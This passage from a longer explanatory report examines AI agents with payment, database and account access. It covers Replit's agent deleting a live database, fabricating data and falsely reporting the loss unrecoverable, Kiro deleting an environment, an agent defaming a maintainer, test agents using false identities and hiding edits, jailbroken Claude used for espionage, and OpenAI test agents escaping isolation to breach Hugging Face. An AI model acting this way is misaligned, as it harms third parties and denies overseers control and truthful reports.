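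The position is different if an agent obtains access that the account holder didn't give it. Suppose a woman's agent finds her husband's banking password in a shared folder and pays a bill from his personal account. He didn't give the password to the agent, its developer or, presumably, his wife. If the agent counts as her tool, she initiated the transfer without authority. As long as he doesn't benefit from the payment, he has a good claim against his bank. Treating an agent as a tool can therefore protect someone whose password it takes, though it works against the person who uses the agent.

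*Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), an article by the American law firm Goodwin, says it is "largely settled" whether the user or the bank is responsible for an agent's payments. It says that someone who gives credentials to a third party, "human or AI", is responsible for what that party does with them, unless the bank ignored a notice withdrawing permission or breached its own security procedures. But a white paper from the Consumer Bankers Association, which represents banks, says the existing rules have "an uncertain application to agentic payments."

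Goodwin is probably right about the usual result, since most ways of applying the definition leave the user paying. But the association has a point about the reasoning, because the rules assume that a person makes every transfer. No US court or regulator appears to have published a decision applying the exception to an AI agent, and State of AI, an anonymous website, also reports that neither has settled the question. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which is responsible for Regulation E, could clarify it by stating in the official commentary whether giving an agent a login counts as furnishing an access device.

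Goodwin sees more legal risk in disputes between users and the companies that run the agents. OpenAI had told customers that Operator would ask before buying, and it admitted that Operator hadn't. A customer with a larger loss might sue on that basis without proving anything about access devices. Few people would sue over $31.43, which may be one reason judges have said so little about agents' purchases.

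## Agents with passwords and accounts of their own

A payment limit caps what an agent can lose on a purchase, but no similar limit applies to the damage it can do with a password to a company's database or an account that can publish anything on the internet. Since 2025, agents with this kind of access have deleted live systems and attacked a stranger's reputation, in most cases without bypassing any security controls.

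### The database that Replit's agent deleted

Replit is an online service where customers describe a program in plain language and an agent writes it, a practice known as vibe coding. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, which runs an online community and events for people starting software businesses, tried it in July 2025. He spent more than $600 in a few days, according to Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database*.

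By the eighth day, according to Tom's Hardware, Lemkin was complaining of unapproved changes, overwritten code and made-up data. He had the agent write an apology email and found half-truths in that too. On the ninth day he discovered that it had deleted a live company database. Fortune (2025) reports the loss of data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

He had explicitly told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). A "code and action freeze" was also in force, which meant that no person or program should alter the live system. SFist (2025) quotes another instruction to "always show all proposed changes before implementing."

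But the freeze left the agent connected to the live database and able to delete it. Lemkin's prohibition was text in a prompt, and apparently no permission rule in the harness enforced it.

When Lemkin confronted the agent, it called the deletion a "catastrophic failure of judgment" and said that it had "panicked". This is poor evidence of what went wrong, because a model asked to explain a disaster will produce a plausible explanation, and panic is plausible because people often mention it when they explain disasters.

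The agent also told Lemkin, falsely, that he could not recover the data. He tried a rollback anyway, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, and got his data back, according to the technology blogger Vanlightly. The Stack pointed out that Replit's own quick-start guide explained that a rollback reverses database changes. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have lost the data permanently.

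Lemkin was already complaining about fake data before he found the database gone. This makes it doubtful that all of the agent's fabricated reports and user data were an attempt to cover up the deletion, as SFist describes them. AI Incident Database's *SaaStr*, an entry in a public catalogue of AI failures, also lists made-up test results. The agent seems to have fabricated information repeatedly, which gave its owner a reason to distrust its reports well before the ninth day.

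Replit's chief executive apologised. The company then separated customers' development databases from their live ones and made rollbacks safer, according to Geeks Around Globe. The separation matters more, because an agent that works on a copy can't destroy the live data.

Google's Gemini CLI, another programming agent, had the same problem as Replit's agent. Within days, Vanlightly came across a user whose files it had deleted while he was trying it out.

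### Amazon and the *Financial Times*

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that an agent had caused an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. Four people familiar with the matter said engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's programming agent, make changes to a system in mid-December. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the outage lasted 13 hours.

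Amazon published a rebuttal that blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The interruption affected AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending, in only one of AWS's 39 regions. According to The Decoder, that region was one of two in mainland China. Amazon says that no customer contacted it about the interruption. The incident was small compared with an earlier AWS outage, in October 2025, which lasted 15 hours and took ChatGPT offline.

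The two accounts overlap more than their tone suggests. Amazon did not specifically deny in its rebuttal that Kiro carried out the deletion, and the newspaper's sources agree that access was a problem. Employees told the Financial Times that AI tools had the same permissions as the engineers who used them, and that the engineers had skipped the usual approval by a second person. Amazon told the newspaper that Kiro asks for authorisation before acting unless someone changes the setting, and that the engineer involved had "broader permissions than expected".

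If both accounts are right, the outage required both overly broad permissions and an incautious repair, and avoiding either would have prevented it. Amazon argues that any developer tool, or an engineer working by hand, could have caused the same outage. That is true of the permissions but less convincing about the choice of repair, because an ordinary tool deletes an environment when someone tells it to, while Kiro itself chose deletion as a way to solve a problem.

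Amazon sells Kiro and has a reason to clear it of blame, while the Financial Times relied on anonymous employees, some of them unhappy about a company target for 80% of developers to use AI for coding every week. Employees also told the newspaper that an older Amazon tool had been involved in another outage. Amazon first replied that "in both instances, this was user error" and that the other incident had not affected a customer-facing AWS service. It later called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". Amazon's statements could both be true if the second incident was purely internal, but outsiders can't check.

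GeekWire reports that many outlets repeated the story as an example of the risks of AI agents. Amazon seems to have thought its access controls needed fixing, since it now requires a second person to review access to live systems, whether or not the engineer is using an agent.

### Least privilege

The principle of least privilege, a rule security engineers have had since the 1970s, addresses this problem by giving each user and program only the access its task requires, and only for as long as the task lasts. For example, an agent that researches public information may need neither unrestricted internet access nor credentials for sensitive systems, according to Live Science.

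Suppose Lemkin had wanted his agent only to redesign a page that lists executives. He could have given it four different levels of access.

| Access | What the agent could do | Worst result |
|---|---|---|
| Full control of the live database | Read, change and delete every record | All the records disappear |
| Permission to edit live records but not delete them | Overwrite names and companies | All the records are wrong, and perhaps nobody notices for weeks |
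| Permission only to read live records | Display or copy them | The records leak, but the originals survive |
| Full control of a copy filled with invented records | Anything, within the copy | Someone has to make a new copy |

The last option is enough for designing a page, and Replit has brought its service closer to that option by separating databases. The second option shows why banning deletion alone would not have fully solved the problem.

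Replit's agent and Kiro used access they already had, without stealing a password or breaking into anything. The systems carried out the deletions because the requests came with valid credentials, just as Instacart accepted an order for eggs from a logged-in customer. This supports the dependence argument's practical advice to issue fewer credentials. But people who know that advice can still fail to follow it. Few companies understand access control better than Amazon, yet Kiro had enough access there to carry out a deletion.

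Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to ordinary software. A payroll program performs the same steps every month, so its owner can list the files it needs, but an agent works out its steps as it goes. If the operator grants too few permissions, the agent will keep stopping to ask for more, which tempts engineers to lend it their own.

A written instruction is not enough to restrain an agent. Loris Degioanni, the security-company founder, told Live Science that "a boundary an agent can talk its way around" isn't an effective one. Replit's agent broke the code freeze, which was only a written instruction, without having to persuade anyone.

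### Who bears the loss under the contract

When an agent destroys a customer's data, the contract between the customer and the supplier may decide who pays. According to Dickinson Wright, one of the biggest builders of AI agents has updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Under such a term, the office manager's company would bear the cost if its agent wiped the customer list, even if the model had failed to follow an instruction.

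Such terms are defensible because the customer decides which passwords the agent receives and whether to keep backups, and the developer may know about neither. If developers had to pay for every deleted database, they would raise their prices, and careful customers would pay for the mistakes of careless ones. Amazon explained its outage in a similar way, treating whoever sets the permissions as responsible for the result.

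Lemkin's experience shows the problem with making the customer bear the whole loss. He had told the agent to change nothing. The most useful precaution was separate databases, which Replit could build once for all its customers, whereas each customer would have had to discover the need for them alone. A supplier that never pays for losses has less reason to build such protections. Replit acted quickly in this case, but Lemkin had a large audience and posted about the deletion as it happened.

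Third parties can also bring claims against a customer. If the customer's agent damages a supplier's records, for example, the supplier may sue the customer, who under these terms could not recover the money from the developer. Dickinson Wright warns that businesses are caught between contracts like these and a legal system moving toward holding them liable. The firm has some interest in the warning because it advises businesses on such matters, but the problem is real.

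A contract generally binds only the parties that agreed to it, so these terms can't take away an outsider's right to sue the developer. Many of the people agents affect are outsiders who never chose to deal with one.

### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts. People download it about 130 million times a month. Maintainers review changes that outsiders propose and decide which to accept. Shambaugh explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that Matplotlib's maintainers began requiring a human who understands the change to be involved after a surge of poor proposals written with AI.

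In February 2026 an account named MJ Rathbun on GitHub, a website where programmers share and review code, proposed a small change to make Matplotlib faster. The account belonged to an agent running on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run agents on their own computers. Shambaugh closed the proposal because he had set the task aside for human beginners. He writes that he spent longer describing the task than doing it would have taken, because he wanted newcomers to have something to learn from.

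The agent then looked through Shambaugh's past contributions and published a post of about 1,100 words on its blog, accusing him of prejudice, insecurity and hypocrisy. It linked to the post under the closed proposal. According to Shambaugh, the post presented invented details as facts and used personal information found elsewhere on the internet.

A second post on the same blog, Rathbun's *Two Hours of War* (2026), summarises the charge of hypocrisy. Matplotlib had accepted a change by Shambaugh that made some code 25% faster, and he then rejected one that gained 36%. The 36% figure is correct, since the running time fell from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds, but the comparison ignores Shambaugh's reason for closing the proposal. The maintainers later decided that the gain varied too much between machines to justify the change, so they would have rejected the code regardless of who wrote it.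 The post also lists "research is weaponizable" among its lessons.

The attack had some effect. About a quarter of the online comments that Shambaugh saw sided with the agent, usually where someone had linked directly to its blog. This is only his impression of comments about himself, but it fits the research on persuasion, in which participants could rarely tell which of an AI's claims were false. Ars Technica then published an article with quotations attributed to Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up, and later withdrew the article.

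Shambaugh was prepared for the attack in ways he thinks most people would not have been. He knew how OpenClaw worked, recognised that the author was software and not an obsessive who might come to his house, and had time to spend hours that day drafting his own account. The agent posted an apology but left the attack online.

### What the operator wrote and what the agent chose

The agent's operator came forward anonymously in mid-February, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. The operator called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The statement, which Shambaugh reproduces at length, includes SOUL.md, the OpenClaw file that defined the agent's personality. The agent itself can edit this file.

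| Element | Where it probably came from |
|---|---|
| The task of finding and fixing bugs in scientific software | The operator |
| The GitHub activity and the blog, with frequent posts | The operator, who told the agent to set them up |
| Replying to criticism without asking first | The operator, who usually answered its reports with messages such as "you respond, dont ask me" |
| "Your a scientific programming God!" | The operator, judging by the spelling mistake |
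| "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" | Uncertain, because the operator claims not to know when these lines entered the file |
| The choice of Shambaugh as a target, the research and the accusations | The agent, if the operator is telling the truth |
| The apology | Uncertain, though the operator had told the agent to "act more professional" |

The operator denies having ordered the attack or read it before publication. Shambaugh gives a 75% chance that the agent acted without instruction or approval, 20% that the operator directed or approved the post, and 5% that a human was pretending to be an agent. He bases the first figure partly on the agent's records, which show it working day and night for 59 hours and publishing the attack eight hours in. The posts also followed one another too fast for a person to have researched and written them by hand, and their style differs from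 that of the operator's statement.

This evidence makes it less likely that a human was posing as the agent, but it does less to rule out that a human told the agent what to do. An agent can run for 59 hours and still receive a one-line message in the eighth hour, and Shambaugh acknowledges that the operator could have sent one. No outsider has seen any messages the operator sent. Gizmodo also noticed that a post titled "Today's Topic", which looked like a template, had appeared on the blog before the attack. Shambaugh's odds are a careful guess by someone who has studied the case closely, but settling the question would require the operator's private records.

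Even if the operator didn't order the attack, they had given the agent a place to publish and perhaps a combative character, and they routinely didn't review replies. The agent apparently came up with the idea that a rejected proposal justified attacking the person who had rejected it. Whether the operator was legally negligent is a separate question.

Shambaugh is struck mainly by how tame the personality file is. It contains swearing and bravado, but no order to harm anyone and none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training. It even tells the agent not to be an "asshole". If such a file was enough to produce the agent's behavior, other operators could produce the same behavior unintentionally.

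Least privilege would have helped less here than with a database, because the agent did harm with the access its assignment required, an account for discussing code and a blog for describing its work. Everything it read about Shambaugh was presumably public. The operator could have reviewed each post before publication, or at least those that named a person, but the point of the experiment was to avoid that work. Shambaugh quotes a guide to OpenClaw by Dania Durnas, a writer at Aikido Security, who says it's "only useful when it's dangerous" and advises people not to use it at all.

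The case also weakens the claim that people can always switch an agent off. Shambaugh had good reason to stop this one but didn't know whose computer it was running on. The operator knew, but left it running for six days after the attack. The companies that supplied the models would have had difficulty noticing a problem, because the operator switched between several of them so that none could see everything the agent was doing. GitHub could have closed the agent's account, which would have stopped it from acting there, but the program would have kept running. Activity on the account stopped only after Shambaugh had asked the operator to shut the agent down.

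### AISI's test runs

Rathbun used one name, and Shambaugh knew he was dealing with software. But in July 2026, one of the agents being tested by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) invented several people and used them to pressure another volunteer maintainer.

AISI tested how well seven models could break into simulated computer networks. It gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools, and it switched off the filters developers use to block misuse for hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) records 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet in 10 of the 122 runs, and includes enough figures to calculate how many each model took.

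| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

That makes 21% of the runs for Mythos 5 and 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Mythos 5 percentage is less reliable than it looks because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. Most of the 19 actions came from a single line of activity by one Mythos 5 agent.

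In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It seems to have mistaken the project for part of its challenge, according to Willison (2026), a programmer who summarised AISI's technical paper. The agent researched the maintainers, then created false identities to vouch for the code. When someone objected in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A human maintainer rejected the code.

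A member of the public had also become suspicious and opened the code in an isolated environment. The agent briefly gained access to that environment, as Willison notes, but the isolation prevented anything worse. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

Here the agents acquired access that nobody had given them. AISI had granted the internet connection, but an agent opened GitHub accounts under false names without being told to and entered a stranger's test environment uninvited. Anyone can open an account on a public website, so an agent with an unrestricted browser can easily get accounts of its own.

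Willison was surprised that AISI had not restricted the agents' connection. Given that and the disabled filters, he found it "entirely unsurprising" that the agents attacked real targets. He is right that the set-up made the attacks possible. But all 122 runs had the same set-up, and AISI found no such attacks in 112 of them, so the set-up doesn't fully explain the attacks.

The task explains some of the difference. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt made the agent believe it could not solve the challenge without going beyond its intended scope. AISI thinks that nearly impossible tasks push models toward solutions that overstep limits. Yet some agents behaved this way even when they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly. AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because it assumed that models with safety training would not need that instruction.

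AISI is not certain when the agents treated their targets as real and when they treated them as part of a fictional exercise, and it describes the evidence so far as mixed. The answer matters for judging the model's aims, but the malicious code would have had the same effect on anyone who ran it.

AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on the morning of 28 July and stopped every run within about an hour. The activity had begun on 25 July, so for up to three days AISI had the means to stop the runs but did not know it needed to. The alert came from general security monitoring because AISI had no system for watching this evaluation as it ran.

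AISI has since begun building live monitoring and tighter network controls, and it now checks that each task has a legitimate solution. It already restricted internet access in all its other evaluations. A list of approved websites might have been enough for downloading tools. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people's vigilance. It is now searching its past evaluations for similar behaviour that nobody noticed.

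## Agents used by state-backed hackers in 2025

According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code to spy on organisations in several countries. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025 and calls the group GTG-1002. The group deliberately directed the agent at real targets, whereas the agents in AISI's tests ten months later attacked a real software project without being told to.

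### What Claude did and what people decided

GTG-1002 targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful break-ins. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* gives 30 as the number of organisations breached, but that was the number of targets.

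The hackers built software that ran several copies of Claude at once and connected them to security-testing tools through the Model Context Protocol. They bypassed the safeguards that should have made Claude refuse. Claude then did most of the hands-on work, while people made the main decisions.

| Stage | Claude's part | The hackers' decision |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Which organisations to attack |
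| Looking for weaknesses | Mapped the target's systems and tested possible ways in | Whether to go ahead with the break-in |
| Using stolen passwords | Collected them and worked out what each one opened | Whether to use them on sensitive systems |
| Taking data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by value | What to copy and keep |

In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the work. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting a database and a person spent five to twenty minutes. Anthropic estimates that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign.

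Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. This figure leaves out building the harness. Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that people built it and that it was the hardest part of the whole system. The estimate therefore covers only the work done once the harness was running, not how much total effort the hackers saved.

Claude also claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work, and it presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The hackers had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Claude's false results therefore helped the victims, unlike those invented by Replit's agent.

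### Thin evidence and ordinary tools

Several security researchers doubted the report. Daniel Card called it "a marketing stunt", according to heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. Kevin Beaumont complained on LinkedIn that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, which are traces an attacker leaves behind, such as the addresses of the servers used. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that investigators usually publish these indicators so that other organisations can look for the same attack.

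Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the hacking. But she pointed out that outsiders still didn't know how often people had to intervene, or which tasks the AI had accelerated compared with standard tools.

The complaint that the hackers used ordinary tools is the weaker one. Anthropic had already said in its report that they relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools, and its claim was about who operated the tools. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, replied that such tools were "exactly what we'd expect".

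The lack of evidence is more serious. Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others under private agreements. That helps the recipients defend themselves, but nobody else can check the 80 to 90% estimate, and Anthropic named none of the victims. A company gains little commercially from announcing that spies used its product, but Anthropic also used the report to recommend Claude to people who defend against spies.

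Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, wondered why Chinese state hackers would use a closely watched American model when they could run their own. She suggested that they wanted to be seen. Klein based the link to China on overlaps with earlier Chinese operations, the choice of targets and circumstantial details, such as the hackers' office hours and free weekends.

### The ConnectWise attack

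A case from October 2026 is better confirmed because it doesn't depend on a model developer's account. Microsoft reported that a China-aligned group it calls Storm-0940 had broken into ConnectWise, an IT services company, and then tried to reach its customers. *Chinese-linked hackers use AI to compromise firms globally* (Singh, 2026) reports that ConnectWise's chief executive, Manny Rivelo, agreed that a China state-aligned group was responsible. The Chinese embassy in Washington rejected the allegation.

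Rivelo confirmed the break-in and the likely culprit, relying partly on Microsoft's analysis. The account of what AI contributed comes only from Microsoft.

Storm-0940 used ARTEX, a free program that an anonymous user published in July 2026 for testing a network's defences. ARTEX is a harness for several agents. A person sets the target, one model breaks the job into objectives, other agents plan and carry out the steps, and another reports back, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework* (2026). Microsoft said ARTEX "can use any AI model", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack* (2026). Press coverage of the ConnectWise attack doesn't identify the model Storm-0940 chose.

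One of the two routes the group tried was guessing passwords. Between 10 and 14 October, it targeted 327 accounts at eight organisations, with up to 2,900 failed attempts a minute. More than 151,000 attempts failed, about 460 per account, and Microsoft saw no successful login (International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Warns That China-Linked Hackers Unleash AI-Powered Cyberattacks on US Supply Chains* (2026)).

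The other route used credentials belonging to ConnectWise's backup service, which customers had already allowed into their Microsoft systems. Storm-0940 used these credentials to try to enter the systems of more than 2,250 customers. Most attempts failed, but in the wider campaign the group gained privileged access at some organisations, sometimes within three hours. Microsoft did not say how many customers the group had compromised, and it cautioned that a successful login does not prove that anyone took data.

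Thousands of guesses a minute failed, but valid credentials gave access. Customers had good reason to give the backup service wide access, and anyone who held its credentials had the same access.

Other groups have since started using ARTEX. In November Microsoft named five of them, including Salt Typhoon, a Chinese group known for spying on American telephone companies (Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026)). On 4 December the New York Times reported that officials suspected China-linked hackers of using it to break into systems at several US agencies, including the CIA and the FBI (Khaleej Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026)). This evidence is weaker than Microsoft's. An FBI alert about ARTEX three weeks earlier did not connect it to those break-ins or attribute them to China (Gulf News' *US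 agency breaches raise alarm*).

### Speed, scale or skill

Speed is the easiest of the agents' contributions to document. At the peak of the GTG-1002 campaign, Claude made several requests per second. Help Net Security reported that in one ARTEX case, an agent went from searching public code for credentials to taking data from a victim's cloud storage in five minutes.

Speed also lets attackers try more targets. Klein thought that GTG-1002's work would have taken a team of about ten people without an agent. A low success rate matters less when each attempt takes almost no effort. If one attempt in a hundred worked, a team with time for 50 targets would probably get into none or one, while an agent that tried 2,250 would get into about 22 on average.

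The evidence that agents make hackers more skilled is weaker. Microsoft found no new techniques in ARTEX. Google similarly wrote of the agent frameworks it had studied that "the mechanics of the intrusions remain the same" (Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026)).

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a man in Zhuhai, China, who attacked systems both by hand and with an AI agent, which allows a rough comparison. He was apparently an opportunist working for himself. He had set up the agent, which ran on the Chinese model DeepSeek, to find and attack vulnerable systems. When its first approach failed, the agent researched other weaknesses and picked a more promising one, and Unit 42 found no further instructions telling it to do so. The agent did not break into any systems, while the man, working by hand, stole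 data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 systems.

The man and his agent attacked different systems through different flaws, so comparing them isn't a fair test. Unit 42 thinks the agent failed narrowly and would have got into targets with weaker settings. But the agent also shared the man's entire working folder on the internet, including his access keys and target lists, a mistake that an experienced hacker would probably avoid. This is how Unit 42 learned of the operation.

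Agents can help beginners carry out skilled attacks even when they add nothing to an expert's abilities. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, reports that ARTEX has let criminals with few resources carry out complex attacks. Google has found one operation in which agents identified the flaw behind a newly released security fix, wrote an attack and launched it without human involvement. The flaw was already public, but turning a fix into a working attack used to take a capable programmer.

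Britain's National Cyber Security Centre writes that such tools "trade stealth for speed". They generate heavy traffic and touch almost everything they find, which makes them easier for an alert defender to spot. The agency warns that future versions may be quieter.

### What closing an account can do

The dependence argument partly held in the GTG-1002 case. The hackers needed Anthropic's servers for every step Claude took, and after Anthropic noticed them, it identified and closed their accounts over ten days.

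By then, some of the break-ins had already succeeded. Claude had obtained victims' passwords on the hackers' orders, and closing the hackers' Anthropic accounts did not change those passwords. Anthropic saw signs that the group had passed its access to other teams for longer operations, and those teams may not have needed Claude.

A criminal who runs a downloadable model has no account that the developer can suspend. The developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone can copy them and run the model on their own computers. The developer can't monitor or recall those copies, and a user with the weights can often undo the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests.

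In July 2026 AISI estimated how far these models trail the best closed ones at hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The estimate comes from two kinds of test:

- **Short tasks.** On 70 exercises in particular skills, with five attempts at each, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier.
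- **A simulated company network.** A full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released just under seven months earlier.

AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations, and none include defenders trying to stop the attack. Safeguards barely hindered the downloadable models, which were also cheaper to run than Claude Opus 4.5. A long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

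Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025, after the GTG-1002 campaign. If AISI's tests are a fair guide, by June 2026 a similar group could have downloaded a model probably at least as good at hacking as the one GTG-1002 used. The wider gap in 2025 may explain why the hackers chose an American model, as Saade asked, since it was likely to do the job better.

The gap between downloadable and closed models may have widened since. AISI noted that it could not predict from its estimate whether downloadable models would match the large improvements that closed models made in April 2026. AISI and its American counterpart later tested Kimi K3, which led the other downloadable models but trailed the top American ones by a wide margin (The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*). Kimi K3's safeguards didn't block attacks. A lag gives defenders time to prepare, but last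 year's capabilities remain just as useful against systems that nobody has updated.

Withdrawing the harness is just as hard. ARTEX's developer shut the project down, but thousands of copies, translations and rebranded versions kept circulating (TechRadar's *Microsoft says Chinese and North Korean hacking groups are now actively using*).

Hackers can also use a closed model through someone else's account. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, handled several cases in 2026 in which attackers broke into companies' cloud systems to run AI models at the companies' expense. The bills sometimes passed $100,000 in a day, according to Help Net Security.

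Many criminals still depend on a company that could refuse them. The man in Zhuhai used DeepSeek's own online service instead of looking for a DeepSeek model to download, so DeepSeek could have cut him off. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its systems had refused requests from an account it believes was linked to him, and that it then disabled the account. But he did most of his automated work with a more permissive supplier. Closing an account therefore protects people well only if other suppliers close accounts too.

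Even a downloaded model needs hardware, a connection and a way past the victim's defenses. The man's agent failed because the systems it tried to enter required a login. The victims owned those systems and could block the agent without knowing which model it used.

### A $129 million fraud run by people

In November 2026 American prosecutors unsealed an indictment accusing three men of impersonating company executives and lawyers and stealing about $129 million over more than a year and a half. They allegedly stole this much with AI doing only a small part of the work. The charges are fraud, aggravated identity theft and money laundering (The Korea Times' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs, attorneys* (2026)).

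According to the indictment, an employee in a company's accounts department would get an email that appeared to come from the chief executive, asking for help with a confidential deal. A phone or video call followed, in which AI imitated the executive's voice and sometimes his face. The supposed executive then referred the employee to a lawyer, who told them to wire the money.

A person played the lawyer. Prosecutors say it was usually one of the defendants, Jacob Soall, using a handwritten script titled "Lawyer Call". The other two defendants allegedly helped launder the proceeds. JNS's *Two Israeli men among three charged in $129 million AI impersonation scheme* reports losses of about $4.83 million for a Missouri hospital system and $11.58 million for a British financial technology company.

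Employees with the authority to make payments made them, so no agent had to obtain a password here. One employee at a New York investment firm had already authorised $2.85 million when the firm's operations department stopped the transfer, according to Ynetnews' *Fake CEOs, stolen millions*. If their AI accounts had been closed, the fraudsters might have lost their imitation voices, but they would still have had the emails, the script and the bank accounts.

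### When someone intends the crime

GTG-1002 and the alleged fraudsters used AI very differently, but blame is simple in both cases. The hackers chose whom to attack and approved the break-ins, so they had the guilty mind. The guilty act is also theirs, whether a court treats Claude as a tool or compares it to an innocent agent. Nobody has to decide whether Claude understood what it was doing. If prosecutors prove that the three men meant to deceive the employees, using software to produce the voice won't affect their guilt.

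A hacker who delegates 80 or 90% of an attack to an AI agent is no less to blame for it, just as a person who orders a burglary and approves each stage is no less guilty because someone else carries it out. Krook also treats a user who wants the crime as liable, but warns that responsibility becomes diffuse when the user works through a team of agents that hire people. Blame is even harder to assign when no user ordered the intrusion.

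Agents may make hackers' intent easier to prove. Claude wrote detailed records of each GTG-1002 attack as it went along, and the hackers' approvals passed through Anthropic's systems, which could show when they decided to continue.

Authorities in Europe arrested the three fraud suspects between June and September, and the United States has asked for their extradition. Hackers who work for a state are harder to bring to court because they can usually stay in that state. China denies any involvement in attacks such as the one on ConnectWise.

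## The break-in at Hugging Face that nobody ordered

In July 2026, several hundred OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where programmers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing how well the agents could hack into practice targets. They left the test environment, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from the internet, and used stolen credentials to enter Hugging Face's servers. No person chose Hugging Face as a target, whereas the hackers who used Claude Code in 2025 picked their victims and approved each break-in.

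OpenAI and Hugging Face have each published an account of the break-in, and METR has published an outside one, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is the research group that ran the TaskRabbit test under its earlier name, ARC Evals. Two of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research, another research group, spent six days at OpenAI reading what the agents had written.

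### A hacking test with impossible tasks

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. Each agent receives a target program on a separate practice machine and has to break in through one particular flaw. To prove success, it submits a "flag", a piece of data that it can normally get only from inside the target. Under the instructions, an agent that got in any other way would fail.

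OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block hacking requests to find the limit of what its models could do, as AISI did in its own tests later that month. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, and never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. METR reports that ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the targets cannot be broken into through the specified flaw. OpenAI gives a lower figure, saying that no model had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the tasks, or 22%. Both figures could be right, because a model may sometimes obtain a correct answer without using the specified flaw.

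These tasks seem to have started the trouble. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another came from the 198 that no model had solved. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved.

### From a request for help to an attack

OpenAI started the tests on 7 July and launched at least tens of thousands of agents over the following days. Each was supposed to work alone, but they all installed software from the same internal server. Late on 8 July, an agent with an impossible task noticed traces of the others there and left a message asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

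The agents soon divided up the work. About ten hours after one agent started the message board, another agent with the same task and a much larger computing budget joined, and the founder passed on its notes. The newcomer then sent out hundreds of assignments. METR picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work traceable to this coordinator.

Some agents also ran experiments to get results that would help the others, even though doing so was likely to ruin their own chance of passing. "Recruiters" looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. This is hard to reconcile with the simplest explanation of the incident, that each agent was only trying to pass its own test.

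On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed on the internet, and posted them on the board. Other agents requested access to private datasets in the ordinary way, and a few requests succeeded. Early on 11 July one agent got a Hugging Face server to release private data. Hundreds of agents stopped what they were doing and joined in. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack and found that more than 90% took part.

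By that afternoon the agents could run their own commands on Hugging Face's machines. In less than 13 hours, they went from controlling part of one machine to having administrator access across several groups of machines. In all, they ran code on 41 of the company's data-processing workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

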